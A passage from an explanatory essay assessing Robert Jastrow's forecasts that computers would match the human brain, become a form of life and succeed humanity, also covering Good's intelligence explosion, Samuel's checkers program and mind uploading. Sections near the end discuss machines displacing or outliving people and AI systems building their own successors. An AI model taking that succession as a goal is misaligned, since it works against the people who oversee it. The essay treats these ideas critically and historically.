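| Merkle (upper limit) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2045 | 2036 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2053 | 2043 |

By the same calculation, a successor to the Amdahl could match the brain in 1995, as Jastrow forecast, only if the brain's computing power were about a billion instructions a second, roughly 1/90,000 of Moravec's figure.

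No one can yet say how much of the brain's activity an equally capable computer would have to reproduce, because no one has explained why the brain needs billions of nerve cells to produce so little output. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), which treats this as an unsolved problem, estimates that the senses gather about 10⁹ bits of information a second and that the overall throughput of human behaviour is about 10 bits a second.

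### Whether enough circuits would think

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's capacity would only date the arrival of a sufficiently large computer. To get from there to an intelligent one, Jastrow needed a further premise, which he did not spell out. His reasoning seems to have been this:

1. The brain's abilities come from the number of its nerve cells and the connections among them.
2. Electronic circuits can do the work of nerve cells.
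3. Engineers will soon fit as many circuits, with as many connections, into a small space.
4. The resulting machine will be intelligent.

The growth curve supports only step 3. Step 2 was already in dispute. An earlier *Time* article, *The Cybernated Generation*, reported that most scientists thought people had exaggerated the likeness between computer parts and nerve cells. A Honeywell engineer told the magazine that a computer was at about the level of an amoeba. Step 4 follows only if someone knows how to connect the circuits and what to teach them, since a heap of brain cells can have as many parts as a brain without working like one.

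Gould agreed cautiously with the premise. In his New York Review of Books article, he allowed that the old argument against it might be right, and that intelligence might be an indefinable quality that adding circuits cannot produce. He called Jastrow's view only "not inconceivable". He also reported Jastrow's view that the obstacle had been size, since a vacuum-tube computer would have had to be several times larger than New York to match even an australopithecine. Gould judged this part of the book "conceivably correct in outline". He thus granted that a mind could be made of circuits, but not that engineers would find the right arrangement by the 1990s.

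Size matters less to a computer's intelligence than Jastrow thought. A machine that fills a building can be as intelligent as one that fits on a desk, although it costs more to run and its signals have farther to travel. Jastrow gave compactness more weight than his argument needed, perhaps because it was the easiest thing to extrapolate.

Jastrow did see part of the problem of organisation. In 1977 he compared a computer's memory to pigeonholes on a wall, which store things but don't think and aren't linked to one another. He hoped that chips combining memory with logic would allow a computer to remember by association, as people do. He also expected "programmer-tutors" to spend perhaps twenty years filling each machine with knowledge and giving it graded exercises. A machine built in 1997 would then have finished its education in 2017. Jastrow's 1978 essay omits this delay and describes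 ultra-intelligent machines working beside our best minds on all the serious problems of the 1990s. Engineers could presumably copy one trained machine's knowledge into others, but someone would still have had to discover how lessons turn into general ability, and Jastrow did not offer a method.

An essay in the Christian Science Monitor in February 1981, nine months before *The Enchanted Loom* came out, argued that artificial intelligence had made almost no progress on this. It said that most AI systems "do trivial things impressively", and described programs that seemed clever until one saw how they worked. A program could recognise a face from a line drawing of an exactly positioned profile, but recognising real faces from any angle and in any light was far beyond anyone's hopes. A program that chatted about a person's family relied on rules that a programmer had tailored to that kind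 of talk. Medical programs looked up symptoms in tables and applied rules of probability.

Chess was the essay's most telling example. The best programs already played at master level, and in one test a grandmaster could not tell from the record of a game which player was the machine. Yet the programs treated every position as a new game and searched possible moves without anything like a human plan. A faster computer would search deeper and might one day beat everyone this way. The essay concluded that the hard problems, such as forming general ideas or thinking of a new question, lay across a gap with "no readily perceived bridge".

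This objection is more damaging to Jastrow's forecast than a doubt about the number of synapses. If the methods of 1981 could not lead to general ability, a machine a thousand times more powerful would only have done the same narrow things a thousand times faster. According to the essay, though, there was no reason in principle why a computer should not eventually achieve general ability, and people might even produce a new and superior branch of the evolutionary tree. The disagreement with Jastrow was over whether there was yet any foreseeable way to do it.

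Later optimists separated the question of hardware from that of software. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that it is probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence until hardware is as powerful as the brain, which makes such hardware necessary but not sufficient. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He considered the brain's processing power, the date of equivalent hardware and ways of creating the software separately. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil wrote that few people still doubted that the hardware would come. He conceded that very fast computers would not necessarily have human intelligence, and he looked to the study of the brain for the missing software.

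### Good's intelligence explosion

In Jastrow's forecast, people do all the designing and progress continues at the same rate. Thirteen years before the *Time* essay, the British statistician I. J. Good had described a different course of events in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

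A simple example, not Good's own, shows the difference. Suppose that computers take over their own design once they match the brain, and that a designer ten times as capable works ten times as fast. The first tenfold improvement takes eight years, as on Jastrow's curve. The next takes under ten months, the one after that takes about a month, and the whole infinite series takes less than nine years. On Jastrow's curve, three tenfold improvements take 24 years. Real machines would need time to run experiments and build factories, so design might not speed up this much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described Good's idea as a question about the returns from investing intelligence in making more intelligence, and treated it as an open problem.

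Good also disagreed with Jastrow about what the first such machine would require. He thought that its designers would have to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. He was not worried about memory capacity, because he estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the 1960s could already store that many. But he found human recall close to magical. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a vast network of artificial nerve cells, working in parallel and learning from reward and punishment, so that teaching it would be like teaching a child. It would also have to be very good at ordinary language, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them.

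The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. If so, machines would match human intelligence only briefly before surpassing it.

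Jastrow came close to this idea once, when he ended the 1977 article with a prediction by Marvin Minsky of MIT. Minsky predicted that a machine with average human intelligence would start to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable power soon afterwards. The prediction came from an article in *Life* by Darrach (1970), who reported that Minsky expected the machine in three to eight years, while others in the field thought this wishful and asked for fifteen. By 1977 Minsky's eight years had almost passed. Jastrow left out the dates and wrote that the machine would come "ultimately".

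### Computers in the 1990s

Jastrow counted on two devices for the fifth generation, bubble memories and Josephson junctions, but neither became dominant. Several large manufacturers gave up bubble memories in the early 1980s, as the prices of ordinary chips and magnetic disks were falling faster. Josephson junctions are very fast switches that work only at temperatures near absolute zero. In 1983, IBM stopped its project to build a computer from them.

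Computers still improved quickly because silicon chips kept improving. ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, did 5,000 additions a second. In 1997 the supercomputer ASCI Red was doing a trillion calculations a second, a tenfold gain about every six years. Jastrow's growth rate was therefore too low for the largest machines. Despite his mistake about the components, he was right that the trend would outlast any one of them.

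ASCI Red filled a large room and was still a hundred times too slow to match the brain, by Moravec's estimate. Ordinary computers were much further behind. *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, a calculation posted to a mailing list in December 1997, estimated that a workstation had about a millionth of the brain's memory and speed. That was the year Jastrow had expected a brain-sized memory to fit on a desk. Moravec had estimated a gap of about the same size in 1978. Computers had improved greatly in those nineteen years, but estimates of the brain's capacity had also grown.

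The best-known thinking machine of the decade was Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). It won by searching through far more positions than a person can, much as imagined in the Christian Science Monitor's essay. Jastrow had told *Penthouse* that the machines of the period would be "very strong, very narrow", and Deep Blue fit that description. But he had also promised machines that would help to run a complicated society, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess and, unlike a new Ph.D., could not learn another subject.

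Others besides Jastrow expected much more from the 1990s. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a project to build what it, too, called a fifth generation of computers. Creative Computing (1984) reported that the government would spend about $450 million over ten years, that industry would match or double this, and that the project aimed to produce intelligent computers for the 1990s that could converse in ordinary language. The project ended without producing them.

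### The forecast and AI in late 2026

In 2000 the Christian Science Monitor's essay looked much more accurate than Jastrow's forecast, but by late 2026 it no longer does. A single AI system can now converse on almost any subject, translate, write software and prove new theorems. Ordinary phones recognise their owners' faces in poor light, a task the essay had described as hopeless. AI systems still make mistakes that a careful person would not, and their abilities are uneven, but they are not narrow in the way the programs of 1981 were.

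If the mid-2020s count as the arrival of roughly what Jastrow had in mind, his date was about thirty years early. On his slower curve, a thirty-year delay corresponds to an error of about 5,600 times in the ratio of brain to computer. Later and better-informed writers have disagreed by more than that about the size of human memory. His date was about as accurate as anyone could have expected from such poor information.

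The error of method is more serious, and it has been put to something close to a test. In 2012 an American supercomputer called Sequoia reached about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which was Kurzweil's figure for the human brain. It was used to simulate nuclear weapons, and no general intelligence appeared in it. A defender of Jastrow can answer that Sequoia's circuits were not connected like a brain's, but this concedes that the arrangement matters as well as the number, and Jastrow's curve gave no date for the discovery of the right arrangement.

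The method that worked was much closer to what Good had described. Present AI systems are artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware. Engineers train them on huge quantities of text and images instead of writing out the networks' knowledge as rules, then improve them with rewards for good answers. All of this takes more computing power than anyone had in 1981. The essay in the Christian Science Monitor was therefore right that no bridge was in sight, but more powerful hardware turned out to be a large part of it. Networks of much the same design have become more capable as engineers have made them larger, which is good evidence for the possibility Gould allowed, that a great enough increase in quantity can produce something that looks like insight.

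Miniaturisation mattered, but not in the way Jastrow imagined. He used the billion-watt computer the size of a skyscraper to illustrate how clumsy an artificial brain would be. Companies now plan AI data centres that use about a billion watts. Such a centre trains new systems and serves millions of people at once, so it is not the equivalent of one brain, but it is useful despite its size.

None of this shows that computers have reached parity as Jastrow defined it. An artificial neural network is not a copy of a brain, and researchers still do not agree on how much computing a brain does. Performance on a task is also a poor measure of capacity, since a machine may outdo people with far less capacity than a brain or fall short of them with far more. Jastrow's curves could cross on one measure and remain far apart on another, as they already had for arithmetic and memory in 1977.

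Good's argument matters more than Jastrow's curve for what happens after computers match the brain. AI systems now do some of the programming and research used to build their successors. If their share of that work keeps growing, the rate Jastrow measured when people did all of it will be a poor guide to how fast machines improve.

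## Why Jastrow called computers a form of life

Jastrow thought computers would both match the brain and be alive. When Ballad asked him in *Penthouse* how he could call them living, he answered, in a passage Afflictor reprints, that computers react to stimuli, think, reason, learn from experience and are evolving "at a dynamite speed". He admitted that they do not reproduce sexually and do not die "unless we want them to die".

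In *Time*, Jastrow compared the computer to an "electronic monkey" that imitates life. He argued that the imitation improves as computers become more complex, until the line between the original and the copy blurs. He thought that in about fifteen years people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life".

The *Penthouse* list is a strange test for life. Oak trees and bacteria are alive but do not think or reason, and even a thermostat reacts to a stimulus. Most of the list describes an intelligent animal, and it omits growth and metabolism, which a biologist would probably mention first. A computer that talks exactly like a person gives us a reason to think it intelligent, but not to think it alive, since people can talk because they are intelligent and not just because they are alive.

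Jastrow admitted that computers lack sex and death, but these matter less than he supposed. Bacteria multiply without sex, and a bacterium that splits in two leaves no dead cell behind. A more serious objection to calling computers alive is that they do not reproduce at all.

### Reproduction and food

Jastrow answered that people handle reproduction for computers and feed them electricity. Depending on another species does not stop something from being alive. Seedless banana plants are alive, though they would not spread far unless growers cut off their shoots and replanted them. But a banana plant grows its own shoots, while a factory has to assemble each new computer from parts. Burck (1964) had already pointed out in his *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that even the lowest species can live and reproduce without human instruction, which no computer could do.

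The comparison between electricity and food is also incomplete. Food gives an animal both energy and the material to build and repair its body. Electricity gives a computer only energy, so people would have to provide the spare parts too.

### Silicon in chips and silicon in cells

Silicon lies directly below carbon in the periodic table, and atoms of both elements can form four bonds. Chemists and science-fiction writers have therefore wondered whether organisms elsewhere might build their cells from silicon compounds. Such creatures would feed, grow and reproduce by chemistry, as we do. The silicon in a computer chip, by contrast, is a crystal that current passes through without changing it chemically. Engineers control how well it conducts by adding traces of other elements.

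Jastrow conflated these two ideas when he told *Penthouse* that silicon resembles carbon but can enter "a sort of metal structure". The resemblance has no bearing on whether a computer can think or live. His argument was really about circuits, whatever they were made of. Early computers used vacuum tubes, and the bubble memories and Josephson junctions he expected next relied on magnetic garnet and superconducting metals, not silicon.

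*Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, also considers whether machines of iron and silicon might count as "ferrosilicon-based lifeforms". It suggests that artificial beings would have much less need for a biochemistry because they could be repaired by replacing their parts.

Jastrow also claimed that silicon brains could be unlimited in size and that silicon was "essentially immortal". In a passage of *The Enchanted Loom* quoted in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, he imagined life in "indestructible lattices of silicon" that could last for ever. A silicon crystal is very stable, but electric current gradually wears out a chip's fine metal wiring, and heat, moisture and radiation can all damage the chip. Few computers work for as long as a person lives. Programs and data can outlast them because people copy them onto new machines, much as genes outlast the bodies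 that carry them. A silicon mind might survive indefinitely in this way, but its survival would depend on copying and a steady supply of new hardware rather than on the durability of silicon.

Jastrow was closer to the truth about size. Signals take longer to cross a larger computer, which limits how big it can usefully be, but the limit is high. A fast nerve fibre carries a signal at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A computer the size of a city could therefore send signals between its farthest parts faster than a brain can.

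Neither claim helps to show that computers are alive. Granite is durable and comes in very large pieces.

### Drives and the checkers program

In *Time*, Jastrow considered the objection that computers lack the drives and emotions of living creatures. He replied that programmers can give computers any useful drive, just as nature programmed drives into our ancestors to help them survive. He added that computers, like people, work better and learn faster when motivated. As evidence, he cited Samuel's checkers program, which he said had acquired a "will to win" when Samuel forced it to think further ahead whenever it was losing.

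Samuel's two main papers on the program do not describe this. Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. The score combined features such as the number of pieces and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. The program assumed that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

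Samuel tried two methods of learning. In the first, the program stored positions along with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and found a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played rather better than an average novice.

The second method changed the weights. Jastrow wrote of two IBM computers playing each other, but Samuel had one program act as two players, Alpha and Beta:

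1. After each of its moves, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with the score it now got by looking ahead.
2. If the two differed, it adjusted its weights so that its first impression would be more accurate next time.
3. Beta kept the same weights throughout the game.
4. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program set its most important weight to zero, in case small changes had led it into a dead end.

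After 28 games, the program's opponents called it a better-than-average player, but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

The program's search depth depended mainly on whether a capture or an exchange was coming, regardless of who was winning. One rule did consider a large lead, but its effect was the opposite of what Jastrow described. Once the search was eleven moves deep, it stopped if either side was more than two kings ahead, because Samuel saw no point in exploring a game that was already decided. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel listed among the program's most glaring defects that it could not change its mode of play as the tactical situation changed. He tried to fix this by giving extra weight to the strongest and weakest aspects of the program's position, but the results were disappointing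 and he put the idea aside.

Jastrow may have been thinking of what Samuel called a "sense of direction". A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, so early versions of the program could find a win down every path and did not favor the shortest. Samuel made each score count for slightly less the further ahead it lay. The program then took the most direct route to a win when ahead and delayed defeat when behind. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed without this sense of direction. Jastrow was right that the program needed something like a goal to learn, but it did not try harder when it was losing.

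The 1959 paper contains a better example of a programmed drive than the one Jastrow chose. Samuel himself decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and its learning would have made it better at losing them. So a programmer can choose a machine's goal, and the machine can then become very good at pursuing it.

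Samuel did not think this amounted to a will. In a 1960 article in *Science*, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer. He argued that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as the machine's. Jastrow could have accepted the second option, since he thought that nature had programmed us. Where a goal came from does not settle whether the machine really has it. Samuel allowed that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he told Burck that the chance of anyone building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. In 1981, the year of *The Enchanted Loom*, Samuel wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that the fears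 of automation expressed by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had been "largely unjustified".

Jastrow's reply answers the objection that a computer cannot have goals. But a programmed goal makes a machine more like an agent without making it more like an organism. Hunger and fear help keep an animal alive, and they evolved because animals without them left fewer offspring. Winning at checkers did nothing to keep Samuel's program running.

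### The champion it beat

The champion in Jastrow's story was Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut who lost one game to the program in 1962. McCarthy and Feigenbaum, two leading AI researchers, wrote in their obituary *Arthur Samuel* (1990) that Nealey was the state champion and ranked fourth in the country. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind Chinook, a much stronger checkers program, looked into the game and disagreed. According to his account, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey called himself a master but had never played in the leading tournaments and did not win the state title until 1966.

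Neither side played the game especially well. According to Chinook's analysis, the position was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he gave up the last piece guarding his back row and let the program have a king. Nine moves later the program blundered, but he missed the chance to draw.

The claim that Nealey had gone eight years without defeat comes from his own comment on the game, in which he wrote that no human being had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954, "when I lost my last game". It is hard to judge his strength from this record without knowing whom he had played, and Schaeffer thought he had earned his reputation against local players.

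Nealey won the rematch, played by post, with one win and five draws. By Schaeffer's account, the program played four games in 1966 against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel's own record of a 1965 match shows a slightly better result. The world champion, Walter Hellman, won four games by post but drew a hurried game across a board. Samuel reported in 1967 that the program still could not outplay the masters. Later, in an unfinished draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he admitted that even players below master level had found its weaknesses, and called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had merit.

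The program is still important because it learned to beat the man who wrote it. That is good evidence for Jastrow's claim that computers learn, but poor evidence that machines of the 1960s were beating champions, and no evidence that motivation helped them do so.

### What silicon beings would want

When asked what purpose such beings would have, Jastrow said he did not know what their "kicks" would be. He guessed that they might enjoy something like our music, art and design, or search for order and harmony in the universe, and that curiosity might drive them. They would have none of our emotions, he thought, but perhaps some of their own.

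Jastrow gave no evidence that silicon beings would have these tastes, and his account of human taste gives reason to doubt it. He said our feeling for music and words developed because it helped our ancestors survive on the African savannah. Silicon beings would have no such ancestors, so that history would give them no reason to enjoy anything like music. His account of programmed drives suggests that they would want whatever their makers had programmed them to want, deliberately or by mistake, so a machine built to win or lose at checkers would have no reason to contemplate the cosmos instead.

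Curiosity is the most plausible of Jastrow's guesses, because information is useful for almost any goal. He described beings that enjoy discovery, much as physicists do, but a machine that gathers information to achieve something else need not enjoy it and might stop looking once it knew enough.

### Life as evolution and life as organisation

Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but a common one, which a NASA panel adopted in 1994, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Computers fail every part of it because they depend on people, work electronically rather than chemically, and do not breed, as Gould objected in The New York Review of Books. When Jastrow said that computers were evolving, he meant that engineers kept designing better ones.

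A defender of Jastrow's view could drop the word "chemical" as biased towards carbon, but the other two requirements would remain. Counting people, factories and computers together as one system that reproduces wouldn't help much either. That system might qualify as living, but the computer would be only a part of it, as a tooth is part of an animal.

The closest parallel to evolution in Jastrow's evidence occurred inside Samuel's program, which varied Alpha's weights, tested them in games, and copied the winning weights to Beta. But only a set of numbers survived and spread, and most of the changes came from experience rather than random copying errors.

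Other definitions of life depend on what a system does or how it is organised, and allow it to be made of anything. An essay in Cosmic Search, a magazine about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, described life in terms of thermodynamics and argued that nature favours the evolution of "heat engines and computers". This approach is more favourable to Jastrow's view, but it needs some further condition, because a refrigerator also takes in useful energy and gives off heat. An organism uses the energy to maintain and rebuild itself, which ordinary computers do not do.

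Machines could in principle reproduce. In the late 1940s von Neumann worked out how an automaton could follow instructions to build a copy of itself, and then copy the instructions too. In 1987 Christopher Langton brought together researchers with similar interests at Los Alamos for the first workshop on artificial life. In his preface to its proceedings, quoted in *An Artificial Life Anthology* (2026), he described their shared approach of starting with simple parts that follow local rules and letting complicated behaviour emerge without central control. Engineers built the computers Jastrow wrote about in the opposite way, by planning the whole machine.

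The biologist Thomas Ray soon produced an example with his program Tierra, from around 1990. Short pieces of code copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processing time. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. Before long there were parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

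Researchers still dispute whether programs like Tierra's are alive or only simulate life. But if anything in Tierra was alive, it was the code, not the computer running it. That code evolved without being able to think, whereas Jastrow's computers would think but could not evolve. Life and intelligence can apparently exist without each other, and his list in *Penthouse* is mostly evidence of intelligence.

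Part of the disagreement is over the word "life." A scientist quoted by Scraps from the Loft accepted that the universe probably contains other highly developed forms of matter, but saw no need to call them life and suggested finding another name. Jastrow could have agreed without changing his predictions about what computers would be able to do.

### Intelligent but not alive

If computers became far more intelligent than people without being alive, humans would still be the most intelligent form of life on Earth, and succession in Jastrow's sense would not have happened. The machines could still displace people, however. Their effect on people would depend on their abilities, their goals and how much control people gave them, regardless of whether biologists classified them as alive.

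Jastrow was content to leave the reproduction of computers to people, but his long-range forecast requires machines that can reproduce on their own. He told *Penthouse* that the sun had six billion years left, and he doubted that the highest intelligence on Earth would remain biological for that long. Machines that relied on people for electricity and spare parts could not outlast people by much. To survive alone, they would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories and build their own replacements. Machines that could do this would meet most functional definitions of life, and they would also evolve if their copies varied and some lasted better than others.

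## What would become of human beings

Machines that could run their own mines and chip factories would no longer need people. Jastrow wrote that as such machines emerged, human beings might live in partnership with them, be replaced by them, or move into them. The first two possibilities appear in both of his 1978 magazine pieces, and the third appears at the end of *The Enchanted Loom*.

### Kemeny's symbiosis

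The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wrote about a symbiosis of people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), long before Jastrow did. His example from nature was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree, because the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the fig's ovary.

In the version Jastrow gave in *Time*, people keep the computers running, and the computer becomes man's "salvation in a world of crushing complexity". He thought people needed saving because a "wiring defect" in the brain stops it from taking in several streams of information at once and acting on them quickly. The brain evolved when life was slower, he thought, and it freezes in a crisis. He told *Penthouse*, in a passage reprinted by Afflictor, that human managers would supply the intuition while silicon entities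 were "controlling and regulating" the affairs of the twenty-first century. It is unclear whether the human managers would still have any control under this arrangement.

Jastrow credited this picture to John Kemeny, whose book *Man and the Computer* (1972) grew out of lectures at the American Museum of Natural History. Kemeny did ask whether computers were a new species. According to Edgar Canty's review in a Creative Computing collection (1976), Kemeny considered their metabolism, locomotion, reproduction, individuality, intelligence and naturalness. Jastrow's remarks about how computers eat and reproduce therefore had a precedent.

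But the partnership in Kemeny's book is between a person at a keyboard and a machine somewhere else. Drew (1973) pointed out in *Review of John G. Kemeny's Man and the Computer* that it depends on time-sharing, in which many people at separate terminals use one central computer at virtually the same time. Kemeny had helped set up such a system at Dartmouth. More than 14,000 people used it each year, and on one busy day 111 of them used it at once.

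Kemeny's book convinced Turner (1973), who reviewed it for Dartmouth's alumni magazine in *Man and the Computer*, partly because it made "no radical assumptions about computers". Kemeny thought that by 1990 every home could have a computer for the price of a black-and-white television, connected to a national network of only nine large machines. People would use it for news, shopping and study. Most American homes still had no computer in 1990, but people were using the internet for these things soon afterwards. None of them requires a computer more intelligent than its user. Kemeny thought that the attempts of the 1960s to teach computers a higher intelligence had often taken more effort than they were worth, and he reminded his readers that computers do only what people tell them.

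None of the three reviewers mentions people becoming unable to survive without computers. Kemeny may have said something stronger elsewhere, since Jastrow was reporting his view of the "ultimate" relation between people and computers and did not cite the book. More importantly, Jastrow kept Kemeny's idea of a union of two species but left out the choice Kemeny gave people. Kemeny said it was up to them whether the computer would be a symbiote or a parasite, and that they would need "enough understanding and enough foresight" to make the partnership wholly beneficial. He wanted a private agency with federal money to develop computer systems for the public.

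Jastrow also expected the partnership to be short, because computers would keep improving and brains would not. But a symbiosis ends only when one side can live without the other, and greater intelligence alone does not make that possible. A more intelligent fig insect would still need figs. Greater intelligence might help computers to manage alone, but Jastrow's essay moves from greater intelligence to the new species without addressing that step. In *Penthouse* he was less sure that the partnership would end. He said that people might continue to serve the silicon brain while it served them, and that unions of this kind might already exist on other planets.

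### Mammals and dinosaurs

Jastrow brought up this lasting union when Ballad asked him whether human beings would die out like the dodo. When Ballad asked whether the computers would triumph in the end, Jastrow said yes, but only in the sense that mammals had triumphed over the dinosaurs, and he did not expect a war.

Mammals succeeded the dinosaurs without defeating them. The two lived side by side for more than 100 million years, when most mammals were small and many were active at night. Mammals spread widely only after a mass extinction had killed every dinosaur except the birds. In 1980, two years after the interview, scientists published the first strong evidence that an asteroid was responsible, so Jastrow could not have known the cause. But he knew the order of events. In *The Enchanted Loom*, he writes that mammals spent 100 million years in darkness and began to move about by day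 once "the ruling reptiles disappeared". If succession followed this pattern, something other than computers would kill off humanity, and computers would inherit the Earth afterwards. He presumably meant only that one dominant group had followed another, without a battle between them.

The lack of a battle is little reassurance. An animal can vanish because a more capable one wants its land or pays it no attention. The dodo died out without a war. Sailors killed some of the birds, and pigs and rats from their ships ate the eggs.

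Succession does not have to mean extinction. Monkeys and apes are still here, although human beings surpassed them long ago. But the surpassed predecessors Jastrow used as examples, *Homo erectus* in *Time* and the dinosaurs in *Penthouse*, are extinct. Gould was blunter about the danger. He hoped in *The New York Review of Books* that thinking machines would teach people how deeply they are embedded in nature, but added that, as any paleontologist knows, "too deep an embedding can lead to oblivion".

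### The scientist in the machine

At the end of *The Enchanted Loom*, Jastrow offered human beings a way to join their successors. In the passage, which Theodore Roszak quotes in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, a "bold scientist" taps the contents of his mind and transfers them into a computer. Jastrow's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. A mind has contents, and one day a scientist will be able to move his own into a machine.
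2. "Mind is the essence of being", so a person is wherever his mind is.
3. The scientist has therefore entered the computer and "now dwells in it". The machine is his body, and he is its mind.
4. He is free of the weakness of the flesh, controls his own destiny and could live for ever.
5. This must be the mature form of intelligent life in the universe.

Gould called it a "final reverie", and Jastrow did write parts of it as a personal impression. Still, it contains an argument.

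Step 2 is hard to reconcile with the same book's division of the brain into an old part and a new one. Jastrow wrote that a tiny electric current in the hypothalamus, part of the old brain, can produce rage, terror or hunger. Parental feeling also comes from these old regions, and he counted it among the sources of the finest human emotions. If the scientist takes only his reason into the machine, he leaves behind his love for his children. If he also takes the emotions of the old brain, at least one silicon being will have the human emotions that Jastrow told *Penthouse* such beings would lack.

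Longevity is not enough to support step 5. Some bristlecone pines are more than 4,000 years old, but nobody thinks this makes them a more mature form of life than humans.

### If the original survives

The third step is the most disputed. The word "transfer" suggests that a mind leaves the brain, but a computer usually moves a file from one disk to another by writing a copy and then deleting the original. It could just as well skip the deletion.

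Suppose that the machine reads the scientist's brain without harming it. He gets up from the table, and a voice from the computer claims to be him. Call the scientist before the procedure A, the man who gets up B, and the mind in the computer C. Most people would say that A is B. By step 3, A is also C. If both claims are true, B and C are identical, since each is identical to A. But B can go home and eventually die while C continues in the laboratory. So it seems that one of the claims must be false, and nothing has happened to B to make anyone doubt that he is the scientist. In that case C is somebody else. The scientist has gained an electronic twin, but he will die at about the same age as he would have without it.

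Destroying the original would leave no one to dispute the copy's identity, but it wouldn't settle whether the copy is the same person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a machine that scans your brain and "faxes" you to Mars, where another machine builds you a new body. He asks whether you would go if you knew that someone would then destroy the original on Earth. He also asks why, if the original were allowed to live, you would be so sure of waking up on Mars.

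Robert Freitas raised the objection in *Xenology* (1979), before Jastrow's book was published. He imagined a synthetic brain that had all of a person's memories and noticed no break in them. "But the original self is dead nevertheless," he wrote, and he said he would hesitate to accept "immortality by proxy". He thought a slow transfer might avoid the problem. In one scheme, which he got from the physicist Jonathan Boswell, an ageing patient spends years connected to a machine through electrodes in the brain. When he goes blind, he can see through the machine's cameras. Later the brain and the machine share the thinking, and when the body dies, the shared mind continues without interruption. Hans Moravec proposed a surgical version that replaces the brain a small clump of cells at a time.

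Whether a slow transfer is safer than a quick one is disputed. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) argues that it is a mistake to prefer the slow one. It also separates two questions that Jastrow treated as one, whether the result has the same identity as the original and whether the person has survived. Someone could hold that a destructive transfer produces a different identity but that the person still survives.

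Moravec (1986) gave the reply that Jastrow needed in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He used "body identity" for the view that a person is the material of one particular body. He preferred "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever carries them. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." He compared a person to a sentence, which is still one sentence when printed in a thousand books and lasts until the final copy is gone. On this view, B and C are one person in two places at the moment of copying, so the contradiction disappears. Living bodies also replace much of their material over the years without anyone supposing that the owner has died, which supports Moravec's case.

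Moravec added a qualification that is awkward for Jastrow. A person is a process as well as a pattern, and two running copies will have different experiences and become different people. In Moravec's view, killing one of them at the instant of copying destroys nobody, but killing one a year later is murder. If the scientist gets up from the table, lives for another twenty years and dies in bed, he and the mind in the computer will long since have become two people. The computer will have kept him only as he was on the day of the procedure. To escape death in Moravec's sense, he would have to die on the table or keep making new copies.

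Moravec more or less accepted this. He thought that a recent backup would save most of a person, and that if someone who had one still feared death, the fear was left over from evolution, like the fear of flying. A believer in body identity takes the same fear as a sign that the backup is someone else. No experiment could settle the matter, because a perfect copy would report a successful transfer whether or not one had taken place.

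*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) summarises the philosopher Derek Parfit's way round the dispute. Parfit argued that what matters is not identity but a relation he called R, the psychological links, such as memory and intention, between a person at one time and a person at another. One person can have these links to two later people without contradiction. The scientist could therefore have everything worth having in survival even though he and the mind in the computer were not identical. This preserves most of Jastrow's hope but not his wording, since the mind dwelling in the machine would be someone related to the scientist in the right way rather than the scientist himself.

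Parfit's account is also odd, because it treats the question of identity as having a definite answer when there is one replica but none when there are several. Whether the scientist is the mind in one computer would then depend on whether a technician had switched on a second replica in another.

### Roszak's reading

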